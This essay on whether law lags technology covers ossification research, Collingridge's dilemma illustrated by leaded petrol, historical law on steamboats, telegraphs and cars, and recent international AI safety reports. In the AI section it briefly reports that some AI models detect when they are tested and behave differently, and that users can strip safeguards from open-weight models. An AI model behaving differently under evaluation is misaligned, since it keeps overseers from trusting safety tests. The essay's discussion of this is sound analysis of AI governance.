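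Pierce's other, stronger objection is that scholars who complain of ossification, himself included, have described it too broadly. Most rules are uncontroversial, and agencies can issue them quickly. Only about a hundred a year raise disputes about large sums of money, and those are the slow ones. A rule on an important new technology would probably be one of these, so an average that includes thousands of minor rules is a poor guide to how long it would take. If it took five and a half years, the figure from the EPA study, a technology that doubled in capability every two years would be nearly seven times as capable when the rule came out.

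Yet Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically studied how long these major rules take. The EPA figure shows only that some rulemaking is slow, but Marchant's argument depends on it getting slower. If an agency is too discouraged to propose a rule, the rule leaves no trace in the official record, so more data on finished rules wouldn't reveal it. Yackee and Yackee admit that they couldn't test for this.

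Other research mostly goes against the broad version of the thesis. A review on the law site Jotwell describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took, and a 2000 study of 71 court cases that found judges had not significantly impeded agencies in pursuing their goals. An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse for proposals that have long been pending.

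The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker safety rule that sat in a White House office for three years, but warns against generalizing from such anecdotes. Simple counts can also mislead. According to another Cato Institute article, the federal code of regulations has grown about fivefold since 1946, but this doesn't show how fast it would have grown under simpler procedures.

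Politics also affects how quickly agencies make rules. *A Race for the Regs*, which uses data from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress had set a deadline. Pierce says that agencies rarely meet such deadlines, but a deadline can speed up the work even when it is missed. If the same agency, under the same procedures, works faster when the politicians above it agree, then political disagreement causes some of the delay that Marchant attributes to institutions.

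### What new technology does to old rules

The work of Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses explains much of how faster technology leads to outdated law. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argues that technology creates legal problems when it lets people do things they couldn't do before. An electric can opener saves time but doesn't require a change in the law. In vitro fertilization (IVF) created a new industry and put embryos outside the body, where the law had never had to deal with them. She identifies four kinds of legal problem that can follow.

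Sometimes people want a law written specifically for a new activity. IVF carried health risks for mother and child, and many people thought it unnatural, so some called for it to be regulated or banned. Such laws can also encourage a technology. Some governments, for example, have required health insurers to pay for IVF.

Sometimes it is unclear how existing law applies to a new technology, because courts can reasonably reach different answers. Junior and Mary Sue Davis, a Tennessee couple, disagreed during their divorce about what should happen to their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to Mary Sue. An appeals court gave the former couple joint control. In 1992 the state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property, and settled the dispute by weighing the two parties' interests.

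A rule can also be clear but cover the wrong things. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects workers who have a disability. With genetic tests, an employer could reject a healthy person who might become ill later. The act probably did not cover that person, because the Supreme Court had read it as applying only to present impairments. Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008. Judges have fixed other rules themselves. An old rule of evidence admitted business records without their author's testimony only if they were original entries or first permanent copies. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so printouts could not qualify, and many courts changed the rule to admit them.

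Finally, the reason for a rule can disappear. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, and allowed nobody to prove otherwise. This made some sense when there was no reliable way to find out who the father was. Courts began using blood tests as evidence in paternity cases in the 1930s, but California did not let them override the presumption until 1980.

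Bennett Moses also explains why careful drafting can't prevent all of this. Suppose legislators require every new car to have anti-lock brakes. The rule is easy to follow, but it shuts out any better kind of brake. They could instead require a maximum stopping distance, which would be fair to every brake now on the market, but would exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The only rule certain to survive every invention would be something like "preserve human life", which would give a car maker almost no guidance. Legislators have to give up some durability to get a rule that people can use. This supports Marchant's claim that statutes assume a static world better than his own ozone example does, since it applies even to legislators who know that the world will change.

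She is wary, however, of describing law and technology as runners in a race. The metaphor implies that each is a single thing with a measurable position. But "technology" includes both the contraceptive pill and the nuclear reactor, which raise entirely different legal questions, and it is hard to say how contract law as a whole could be ahead of or behind either one. Writers have applied the metaphor to railroads, computers, IVF and the internet, usually without asking what those cases have in common.

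The metaphor also exaggerates, because most old laws apply to new technology without any confusion, as Bennett Moses (2007) points out in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*. Traffic rules written before electric car windows still apply to cars that have them. A Massachusetts court had little difficulty deciding whether a name typed at the end of an email could count as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. In *Recurring Dilemmas* she retells a story by the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont official who felt unable to decide a case involving a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

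Bennett Moses calls the legal problems that technology creates "relatively rare and quite specific". She supports this with well-chosen examples, as Marchant does for the opposite impression, and neither counts how many new technologies needed new law. Electric windows are an easy case, and even a few failures could matter a lot if they involved dangerous technologies. But her typology is a better guide to what to look for than the image of a race between law and technology. Someone who says the law is behind on genetic testing, for example, can be asked which of the four problems they mean, since a court may be able to solve one quickly while another may need a statute.

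### When is a rule obsolete?

Marchant says that slow law leaves people with obsolete rules, and many other writers use the word "obsolete" without defining it. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) compares 62 works from 1930 to 2024 that call legal rules obsolete. Ten of the twelve works published before 2000 do not treat technological change as a main cause. Those writers mostly worried that legislatures were good at passing statutes but bad at repealing them, so old ones piled up. In Canada, for example, a court convicted a newspaper's editor and publisher of blasphemous libel in 1977, more than fifty years after the previous conviction.

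Salvador proposes that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to have mainly desirable effects. For example, New York required drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, on the assumption that a person is always driving. Self-driving cars undermine that assumption, even though the rule's wording is still clear.

He finds that this can happen in four ways, and that several may apply to the same rule. People may stop obeying the rule, as they did with copyright once the internet made copying cheap and hard to police. People may obey it without achieving its purpose. His example is a case in which the US Secret Service seized a computer and read the emails stored on it. A court held that the wiretapping law protected messages only while they were in transit, though another part of the same legislation protected stored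 messages, and the plaintiffs won damages under it. The rule may also outlast its purpose, as Salvador thinks the California presumption about fathers did. Finally, the rule may begin to do harm. Landowners once owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", which was harmless until there were airplanes, and American courts then dropped the doctrine.

Salvador regards obsolescence as a normal part of law rather than a defect, since rules go out of date all the time and law develops by replacing them. He thinks writers who worry about the pacing problem are really worried about rigidity, the failure to notice or respond in time. This fits Marchant's cases rather well. The antitrust statute in the Microsoft case was not obsolete, but applying it took too long. The Delaney Clause was a problem of rigidity because two agencies had noticed that it no longer made sense but were not allowed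 to act.

Calling a rule obsolete still involves a judgment about what it is for. Researchers can count how often people break a copyright law, but they can't determine from those counts whether its effects are desirable. Salvador says the California presumption has outlived its purpose because tests can now identify the father. But Bennett Moses notes that a state might still want to stop a husband from disowning a child he has raised, although it would need a new justification. People could disagree about the Delaney Clause in the same way. A shopper who wanted no carcinogens in food at any dose would not have considered it obsolete in 1995.

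## Why not regulate a technology before it spreads?

Slow lawmaking would matter less if legislators started while a technology was still new and few people depended on it. But David Collingridge, of Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people at that stage know too little about a technology's harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) and complain that researchers cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

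The argument depends on the order of two dates. Let *K* be the date when people know enough about a harm to justify acting on it, and *C* the date when changing the technology becomes too expensive for them to attempt. If *K* comes before *C*, legislators have the time between the two in which to act, though a slow legislature may waste it. If *K* comes after *C*, they have no such time, however fast they work. Collingridge took the second order to be typical. (He wrote "costly and slow", not "impossible", so *C* is really a slope rather than a date.)

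### How lead in petrol became entrenched

Lead in petrol is a fair test of the dilemma because Collingridge's unit was studying it shortly before his book came out. He supervised McEvoy's doctoral thesis on lead from car exhausts, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979).

When petrol ignites too early in a cylinder, the engine "knocks", which wastes power and damages the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, announced that a trace of lead in the fuel prevented this, according to Sutton in the magazine Chemistry World. Needleman and Gee describe what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley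 replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York then banned the fuel.

Switching additives was still easy at that point, because factories had been making the lead additive for less than two years. An alcohol additive worked equally well and experts considered it cleaner, but it would probably have earned General Motors and its partners much less. In 1926 the Public Health Service announced that it had "no good reason" to prohibit leaded petrol, according to The Next Web's *Leaded gasoline was poisoning us for a century*.

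Over the following decades, engines and refineries came to depend on lead. Fuel that doesn't knock lets engine designers compress the mixture harder and get more power out of it, so car makers built engines that needed such fuel. Refiners invested in plants whose petrol was good enough for those engines only with lead added. Neither side could easily change alone. A refiner who left the lead out would have sold petrol that made customers' engines knock, and a car maker who designed for lead-free fuel would have left its customers with few places to fill up. Meanwhile, nobody was investing in the alcohol alternative on a similar scale, so switching to it got harder every year. The makers of the additive also had more and more to lose. When McEvoy worked out what removing the lead would involve, he had to treat refineries and engines as a single system.

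Cars were emitting the most lead in the mid-1970s, some 200,000 tonnes a year in both the United States and Europe. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol that decade, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that American cars carried from 1975 to remove other pollutants. European countries followed from the mid-1980s, and nearly every country had stopped using it by 2012. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly, but soils and sediments still contain a great deal of lead.

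The history of leaded petrol fits the late half of the dilemma, that a widespread technology is hard to change, much better than the early half, that its harms cannot be foreseen. At a hearing in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognised the danger. He foresaw both the harm and the entrenchment 55 years before Collingridge's book. Leaded petrol is therefore a counterexample to the opening of a popular version of the dilemma, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* attributes to Collingridge.

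The more careful version, that people knew too little to justify control, is easier to defend. Clark and Henderson were reasoning from the known effects of larger amounts of lead, and nobody in 1925 had measured what the traces in street air would do to a child. But General Motors and its partners had considerable control over whether anyone found out. General Motors paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to run animal experiments, and the company that made the additive required the bureau to submit its drafts for "comments, criticism and approval". Henderson refused to take part on those terms and soon lost his contract with the bureau. For several decades afterwards, almost all research on leaded petrol came from the industry or from scientists it sponsored.

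The most influential of these scientists was Robert Kehoe, who concluded that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 milliliters of blood. People in British cities in the 1970s had between 10 and 25. Kehoe had also found up to 15 in Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry, and he argued that such levels must be natural and therefore safe. The geochemist Clair Patterson replied that the natural level should be about 0.2. Researchers have since found damage to the nervous system at 5 micrograms and below, and no level appears to be safe for a child's developing brain.

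In 1979, after cars had been burning leaded petrol for more than fifty years, McEvoy still thought that most of the evidence against low levels of lead was barely circumstantial, and that conclusive proof might never come. Somebody had to look for the harm, with suitable instruments and without the manufacturer's approval, because use alone had not revealed it.

McEvoy proposed acting without waiting for proof. Nobody could put a value on the benefit of removing lead, so he couldn't compare benefits with costs in the usual way. Instead, he could estimate what each method, such as an exhaust filter, would cost for every microgram by which it lowered the lead in people's blood. Policymakers could then treat the cheapest method as an insurance policy and decide whether the premium was worth paying. They would have wasted the money if lead turned out to be harmless, but otherwise they would have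 prevented damage to children that no later decision could undo. This approach makes the date *K* earlier, because people need to know less before they can justify acting.

### What Collingridge recommended

Collingridge meant the dilemma to introduce a method, although it sounds like a reason to give up when quoted by itself. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he regarded human error as unavoidable, so he put little faith in better predictions. He wanted people to choose technologies that let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, which would push *C* back.

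One of his measures was "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an electricity company expects to need 1,000 more megawatts in ten years. It could build one large station for £1 billion, or twenty small units of 50 megawatts, two a year, for £60 million each, a total of £1.2 billion. If the forecast is right, the small units cost £200 million more. If demand stops growing at 400 megawatts, the company can stop after eight units, having spent £480 million instead of £1 billion. On average, the small units are cheaper if the chance of the lower demand is above about 28 percent.

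Collingridge would have objected to the last sentence because, according to Genus and Stirling, he thought that calculations that reduce ignorance to a probability are deeply misleading. But the comparison is useful even without a probability. A company that doesn't know whether the chance is 10 or 50 percent can still see that it would be paying £200 million for the freedom to change its mind, and that the large station could leave it £520 million worse off.

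He also used what he called the "hedging circle" to explain why planners tend to choose the large station anyway. Planners who fear a shortage forecast demand generously and build enough to meet it. Electricity is then plentiful, so consumers use more of it, and the forecast seems to have been right. The planners never find out what would have happened if they had built less, so expanding the existing system always looks safer than saving energy or generating it in smaller plants.

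He therefore advised keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that still work tolerably well when the assumptions behind them are wrong, and avoiding large, inflexible units. He saw long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and big irrigation schemes in developing countries. He thought competition could make matters worse, because rival firms or countries may all work on improving the same technology while nobody explores an alternative.

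Leaded petrol would have passed most of these tests in 1925. It needed no huge plant or long construction time, and any refiner could have stopped adding lead within days. It became inflexible later, as other people built engines and refineries around it. Collingridge's warning signs work well for technologies that are rigid from the start, but they can miss a cheap ingredient that other technologies come to rely on. His advice to keep options open would have helped more in this case, since a serious effort to develop the alcohol additive would have made lead much easier to give up.

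The lead case also illustrates what Collingridge called dogmatism, the ways people with a stake in a technology protect it from criticism. He thought that experts were often too optimistic, too narrowly technical and too close to the large organizations that commissioned their work. Their bias was hard to detect because some interests could afford far more expertise than others, because officials kept important facts secret, and because a few scientists could dominate a field (the "Kehoe problem"). Collingridge didn't expect to find neutral experts. He thought scientists could reasonably act as advocates as long as opposing experts could criticize them in public, and he wanted that scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched.

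Genus and Stirling think highly of this program but believe it neglects power. Collingridge noticed that the people a technology affects are often missing from decisions about it, but he didn't say how to identify them in advance, bring them in, or give them any influence over companies and ministries that have far more money and expertise. Genus and Stirling say that "responsible innovation", a later movement that draws on his work, has the same weakness. They also doubt that his preference for small steps suits a problem like climate change, which may require large and rapid ones.

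Their criticism about power seems right, and one of his own proposals illustrates it. He wanted interest groups to share power over a technology, with each group holding a veto. Vetoes protect whatever is already in place, so they work well before a technology is entrenched but badly afterwards. A veto for public health officials might have kept lead out of petrol in 1925, but a veto for the companies that made the additive would have kept it in petrol in 1975.

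### Is it a true dilemma?

Many governments have brought a technology's risks under control, so people don't always learn too late. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson examined about forty years of experience to see when the dilemma had been most and least severe.

Parson argues that a new technology often causes a familiar kind of harm. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. Regulators who already know what a pollutant does to lungs and lakes don't need to wait to see what it does when a new kind of factory emits it. In such cases *K* may come before the technology does. Governments have still tended to act late, and they let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up. But the case for controls grew stronger as the number of cars increased and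 as better equipment made it harder to call controls impractical. Parson admits that this pattern counts as a success only if the environment can recover.

Parson argues that the slow and bitter disputes were mostly about newly discovered ways of doing harm. Sometimes the substance was new. In other cases people had used it for years and thought it harmless, or knew it was dangerous but not in such small amounts. Low-level lead poisoning closely fits the last description. So Parson expects an unfamiliar mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than an unfamiliar technology does. This is more useful than the original dilemma because it gives regulators something to check at the start.

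Parson also doubts that control always weakens with time. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, but Parson replies that its safety record has been remarkably good, apart from Chernobyl. He cites estimates that the accident will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, and that American coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Engineers couldn't calculate a reactor's risks precisely, but they could add several layers of protection. There were few plants, competent organizations ran most of them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Civil aviation is safe for similar reasons.

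This is a strong reply to the claim that such risks are unmanageable, though Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge accidents that are both rare and enormous. It only partly answers Collingridge, who also objected that nuclear plants take too long to build and tie up too much capital, which can make even a safe reactor an expensive mistake.

Scientists have sometimes paused research before it produced a technology to regulate. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules once they judged the risk acceptable. It helped that they were a small group who knew each other and relied on public money. Nothing terrible happened, but Parson is cautious about drawing lessons from this, because when so little is known about a risk, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the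 scientists had good judgment or good luck.

Entrenched technologies can still be removed, as leaded petrol and ozone-destroying spray-can propellants were. Late control is therefore possible, but the dilemma is still important because the delay harms people. The effects of lead on children are mostly permanent, so the phase-out came too late for those who had already grown up with it.

Regulating early means accepting some mistakes, and these can be hard to correct because rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. The Delaney Clause, Congress's precautionary ban on carcinogenic food additives, took 38 years to change. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors. Collingridge's question about technologies, how hard it would be to correct a mistake, therefore applies to laws as well.

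Parson proposes that governments intervene earlier in research and development when the stakes are high, with controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn more. He gives the example of gene-editing kits that anyone could buy for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists have them, he argues, a government can do little except hope for the best. Parson acknowledges that flexible controls would require technical agencies to make decisions that now belong to elected legislators. He doesn't dwell on another problem, which is that an agency able to loosen a rule easily when the evidence improves can also loosen it easily when a company complains.

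The policy analyst Adam Thierer, an opponent of early regulation, argues in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that people who call for action "upstream", before a technology has spread, rarely say in any detail what the action should be. This may well be true of many who quote the dilemma, but Collingridge's own recommendations were quite specific. Many of them would require no regulator. For example, an electricity company could choose to build smaller power stations.

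### The evidence dilemma

The argument has recently returned under another name in two international reports on AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

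Bengio and colleagues' argument differs somewhat from Collingridge's. He thought that acting early was hard to justify, and they add that it can be harmful because a bad rule may stay in place. In stating the dilemma, they don't explain why a later remedy would be harder, which was the point of his work on entrenchment. They mostly stress the harm that could happen while regulators wait.

Their report makes no policy recommendations, but it surveys what developers and governments can do without conclusive evidence. A company can release a model to a small group first, to find problems while few people are using it. It can also make an "if-then commitment", a promise to apply a particular safeguard if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The company then decides what to do before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Incident reporting provides earlier evidence of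 harm. Several independent safeguards can back each other up, an approach known as "defence-in-depth", and hospitals or power companies can prepare for the failures that those safeguards don't stop.

Collingridge would probably have approved of most of this list, since nearly everything on it either helps people discover mistakes sooner or reduces the damage from them. He would have been less happy that, when Bengio and colleagues wrote, most of these practices were voluntary and developers generally decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

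The second report came from a panel of 40 scientists and other experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. The United Nations (2026) released it on July 1, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), policymakers need evidence to make important decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". This version of the dilemma is closer to Collingridge's, although the report also gives little detail on what would make it too late.

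The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of the remedies it lists there are ways to learn faster. Researchers can build tests that require AI systems to carry out realistic tasks, since many systems now score almost perfectly on older question-and-answer tests. They can also examine the inner workings of models for signs of dangerous behavior. Developers can keep measuring how their systems behave with real users after release, and report serious incidents.

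These remedies are needed because, as with lead, use alone may not reveal the risks. AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and choose much of what governments get to see. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess independently. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, a problem Kehoe's critics never faced, so a reassuring result may be weak evidence of safety.

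Learning faster brings *K* forward but does not delay *C*. The panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. However, the number of users is a poor measure of how quickly AI is becoming entrenched. Someone who chats with an AI system could switch to another one, or stop, without much expense. This would be far harder for a company that has reorganized its work around AI and laid off the people who used to do that work. According to the panel, factories got clear productivity gains from electricity only after their owners had redesigned them around electric motors. If AI follows the same course, it will become hard to remove at about the time it becomes most useful.

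The panel is cautious about what governments should do in the meantime, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. It suggests that a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary standards and codes, and says that most of the necessary instruments already exist. It also finds that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was blunter when he helped launch the report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

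That advice is easiest to follow for measures that are simple to reverse. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents would be the kind of insurance McEvoy describes. If AI turns out to be safer than people fear, the law will have been a relatively small burden, and legislators can repeal it. If AI turns out to be more dangerous, the reports will help people understand how.

It is much harder to know what to do about open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A developer who holds a model back can still publish it later, which is a strong reason to wait by the test of corrigibility. Yet Collingridge also warned against depending on a few large suppliers, and open-weight models are one of the main ways for smaller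 companies and poorer countries to avoid that.

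## Has law fallen behind technology in the past?

When Marchant argued that law is falling further behind technology, he implied that it used to keep up better. The United States between 1790 and 1920 is a good test of this, because Americans had to fit steamboats, railroads, telegraphs and cars into a legal system developed for horses and sailing ships. In *Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920*, the economic historian Zorina Khan (2004) studied how American law dealt with these inventions and with new medical technologies.

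Khan traced changes in patent and copyright statutes and in how federal judges read them, then looked at the common law, regulation and insurance around the inventions. She found that major inventions often created bottlenecks, where existing rules got in the way until somebody changed them. Judges could clear some bottlenecks with little effort through "adjudication by analogy", treating a new thing as an example of something the law already covered. The larger social changes that came with these inventions required more than that, and Americans came to rely more on federal law and government agencies. Khan concludes that legal institutions showed "a remarkable degree of flexibility".

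### Steamboats and telegrams

A theft on a steamboat shows how judges decide cases by analogy. A passenger named Adams had his valuables stolen from his cabin while travelling overnight from New York to Albany. According to *Legal Reasoning*, a Harvard guide to analogy in law, neither he nor the steamboat company had been careless. Innkeepers had to compensate guests for their losses even when not at fault, but railroads that ran sleeping cars did not. In 1896 New York's highest court decided that the cabin was more like a room at an inn, so the company had to pay. Innkeepers had this duty because guests shut themselves in a private room and have to trust the staff. The judges needed to know whether the same reason applied on a boat, which they could decide without knowing anything about steam engines. The case became a standard teaching example and opens *Steamboats, Broadcast Transmissions,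 and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2012), a chapter on legal analogy.

Steamboats also made an old rule about shipping disputes outdated. English admiralty courts, which heard these disputes, had authority only over tidal waters. This made sense in England, where ships rarely went anywhere else. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1825, when steamboats were already working on rivers far from the sea, and dropped it only in 1851, after a collision on Lake Ontario. In *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*, Novak (2022) writes that the legal historian James Willard Hurst later gave this as an example of a machine changing the law.

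Exploding boilers were a worse problem. Judges could decide who should pay for the deaths, but preventing explosions required someone to test the boilers. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838, about thirty years after steamboats went into regular service. In 1852 it passed a much stronger one, under which federal inspectors tested boilers and licensed engineers. This was an example of the shift to federal agencies that Khan describes.

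The telegraph was harder to compare with anything. A common carrier, a company that carried goods for the public, was responsible for losing them almost regardless of fault. *The Law of Telegraphs and Telegrams*, a nineteenth-century law journal article, considers whether a telegraph company was also a common carrier. One view was that it could not be, because it never took possession of any goods. The article warns lawyers not to press analogies too far in such a new subject, and predicts that judges will disagree.

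Courts disagreed about how to classify telegraph companies. Courts in Georgia, for example, decided that a telegraph company was not a common carrier but a "bailee for hire", someone paid to look after another person's property. *The Legal Character Of A Company Working A Telegraph*, part of an old treatise on contracts, defends the practice of trying established categories first, since nobody needs new law where an old category fits. That is a reasonable way to begin, but the bailee category doesn't fit well either, because a message is not much like property in a warehouse.

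A later dispute was over whether people could claim for distress when a company carelessly failed to deliver a telegram, such as one saying that their mother was dying. The Supreme Court of Texas allowed such a claim in 1881. According to *Telegraph Torts*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, people brought more than 800 such cases between 1881 and 1944. Many rural states accepted the claim, while more heavily urban states rejected it, in what a writer at the time called a "battle of the jurisdictions".

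Khan (2017), in *Enterprise and Incentives for Innovation*, points out that every important innovation has led to litigation about patents, property, contracts and injuries, and she doesn't regard many lawsuits as a sign of failure. She uses the record of civil suits over the telegraph to argue that institutions ultimately resolved the conflicts. But this took a long time, since the first American telegraph line opened in 1844 and courts were still hearing claims about undelivered messages a century later. A count of lawsuits also can't show whether judges solved a problem or people just stopped suing over it, perhaps because they now use the telephone.

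Her evidence is stronger against the idea that our own time is unique. *Trolls and Other Patent Inventions* (Khan, 2013) opens with a description of the nineteenth-century patent system that could be mistaken for one of today's, with headlines about "patent wars", paid lobbyists, and reformers who want to replace patents with prizes. In her chapter *Innovations in Law and Technology, 1790–1920* (2008), she argues that people who think today's technology is uniquely beyond the law underestimate the combined effect of the telegraph, steam engine, railroad, radio, hydroelectric power and commercial flight. Her comparison leaves out everything since 2008. The lawyer Ross Davies makes a similar point in *American Legal Revolutions and How They Happen* (2002), where he recommends a history of railroad law to any scholar "all lathered up" about the internet or human cloning.

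None of this proves that the law of the period was adequate. Khan studied technologies that became important, so her sample would leave out a promising invention that bad law stopped early. Lawsuits also omit people who could not find a lawyer or did not think they could win. And her period includes the decades when, by Ogburn's account, the law lagged in compensating injured workers. He and Khan can both be right about the facts, because judges adapted the law to the railroads quickly while injured workers got very little from it.

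### Cars

The car provides a fuller test because Hurst tried to trace all its effects on American law. Hurst wrote *Chapter Eight—Technology and the Law* (2022) in 1949, but it stayed unpublished for more than seventy years. The manuscript was probably saved from a dumpster in 1991, according to WisBlawg's *UW Law Publishes Long-Lost "Technology & the Law"* (2022). The opening lines in Legal History Blog's *Hurst on Law and the Automobile* (2022) show that Hurst also meant to cover the law's effects on the car.

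American lawmakers were not especially slow to regulate cars. Americans began driving in about 1895, and *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2020) dates the country's first motor vehicle law to 1901, in Connecticut. Other states and cities soon added their own rules on licenses, traffic and equipment. By 1907 state laws varied so much that the car industry and the American Automobile Association asked Congress for a single federal law on licensing and registration, which they hoped would override the state laws.

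Some of the public wanted cars gone. In 1904 crowds in New York City attacked them at least thirteen times, mostly with stones, and the police had to protect drivers on several streets. Pearl thinks these people were reacting to a real danger, since cars had joined horses, trams, bicycles and pedestrians on already crowded streets. In 1908 a writer in a law journal called the car "a veritable terror". But 255 American companies were making cars by then, and by 1912 New York had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. The change from horses to cars in American cities had taken about ten years.

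Existing law covered some of the problems that cars created but not others. Negligence law applied to careless drivers as it had to careless coachmen. In 1908, however, a Massachusetts court held that a town's duty to keep its roads safe for carriages did not require it to make them safe for cars. Hurst cited that case as one in which a new hazard forced judges to reconsider who should bear the cost. He thought machines increasingly created problems that judges could not solve alone and that needed statutes, public money and new agencies.

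Hurst's chapter centers on a list of 119 effects of the car on the law, which Novak describes. Car makers bought parts from so many suppliers that contracts, licenses and franchises became more important. Factory workers were injured and needed compensation. Drivers crowded the streets, which led to new traffic rules, zoning and planning. Oil companies created problems for conservation law. Cars helped to spread disease, and billboards went up along the roads. Couples used cars to have sex outside marriage, which was also a legal matter at the time. Hurst separately listed 148 new criminal offenses in Illinois alone.

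The item on accidents shows how much legal work a single problem could create. States licensed drivers, tested vehicles, required safety glass and made owners prove they could pay for the damage they caused. Courts changed their procedures to handle a flood of lawsuits and developed the rules on negligence and on accidents with several people at fault. Insurers and lawyers worked out how to settle claims without a trial. Nobody designed these changes as a whole. *Hurst on Technology and the Law* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Hurst wrote of the "unplanned paths" that the law had taken.

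Hurst reached 119 by following each effect as far as he could, so the total depends partly on his patience, and another historian could have reached 200. Some items have little to do with the speed of technology. For example, he noted that as more people travelled, more of them met hotels that turned guests away because of their race. Congress banned this in 1964. Legislators had understood the problem for decades and many had opposed a ban, so the law would probably not have come sooner if the car had spread more slowly.

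In lectures at Cornell in 1976, Hurst was much less impressed by the results. He blamed the unregulated mass use of cars for sprawling cities, for heavy spending on highways without much thought about priorities, and for an economy that depended dangerously on making and selling cars. Cars, he wrote, had enabled Americans "to build cities faster than we were able to govern them". He thought technology tended to put society under "a tyranny of countless, accumulating small decisions", with people so busy with each decision that they paid little attention to where they were heading.

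Law can fall behind a technology even when each rule arrives in reasonable time, and this is a better argument for the pacing problem than a list of late statutes. A court can decide who pays for a crash, and a city can put up a traffic light, without deciding whether the city should depend on cars. Nobody may consider that larger question until people have already built their houses twenty miles from work. A historian who counts rules will see that the law adapted but miss this failure.

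Road deaths are the other reason for doubt. In an article summarized in Legal History Blog's *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom attributes fundamental changes in American law to some 3.5 million deaths on the road. She is describing adaptation, but deaths drove it. Congress did not provide for national safety standards for new cars until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. That was 65 years after Connecticut's first law. Drivers were subject to licensing, speed limits and a long list of possible offenses well before manufacturers had to meet a federal standard for their cars.

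Pearl thinks that legal scholars overestimate the importance of law in technological transitions, and that hasty laws can make these transitions harder. Bans, traffic rules and lawsuits all played a part in the move from horses to cars, but costs, convenience and changing tastes did more. She expects the same with driverless cars. People in Chandler, Arizona, attacked them nearly two dozen times in two years, but she doubts this will stop them any more than stone-throwing stopped cars in 1904. She sees less need for lawmakers to act in advance because insurers and consumers will deal with many of the problems.

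Pearl's account is convincing about why people gave up horses. It is less useful for judging whether the law kept up, because a technology can win customers quickly and still kill many people. Law and economics are also less separate than she suggests. Drivers bought insurance partly because a court might make them pay for an accident, and later because states required it. Cars were convenient where governments had built good roads. If Hurst is right about highway spending, public decisions helped create the consumer preferences that Pearl contrasts with law.

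### The Red Flag Act

In Britain, the law came before the car. The Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, limited self-propelled road vehicles to 2 mph in towns and 4 mph in the country. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. Emilio Kyprianou, a law student, recounts this history in a blog post for the Open University. Parliament abolished these rules in November 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 mph. Vermont passed a similar law for steam-powered vehicles in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

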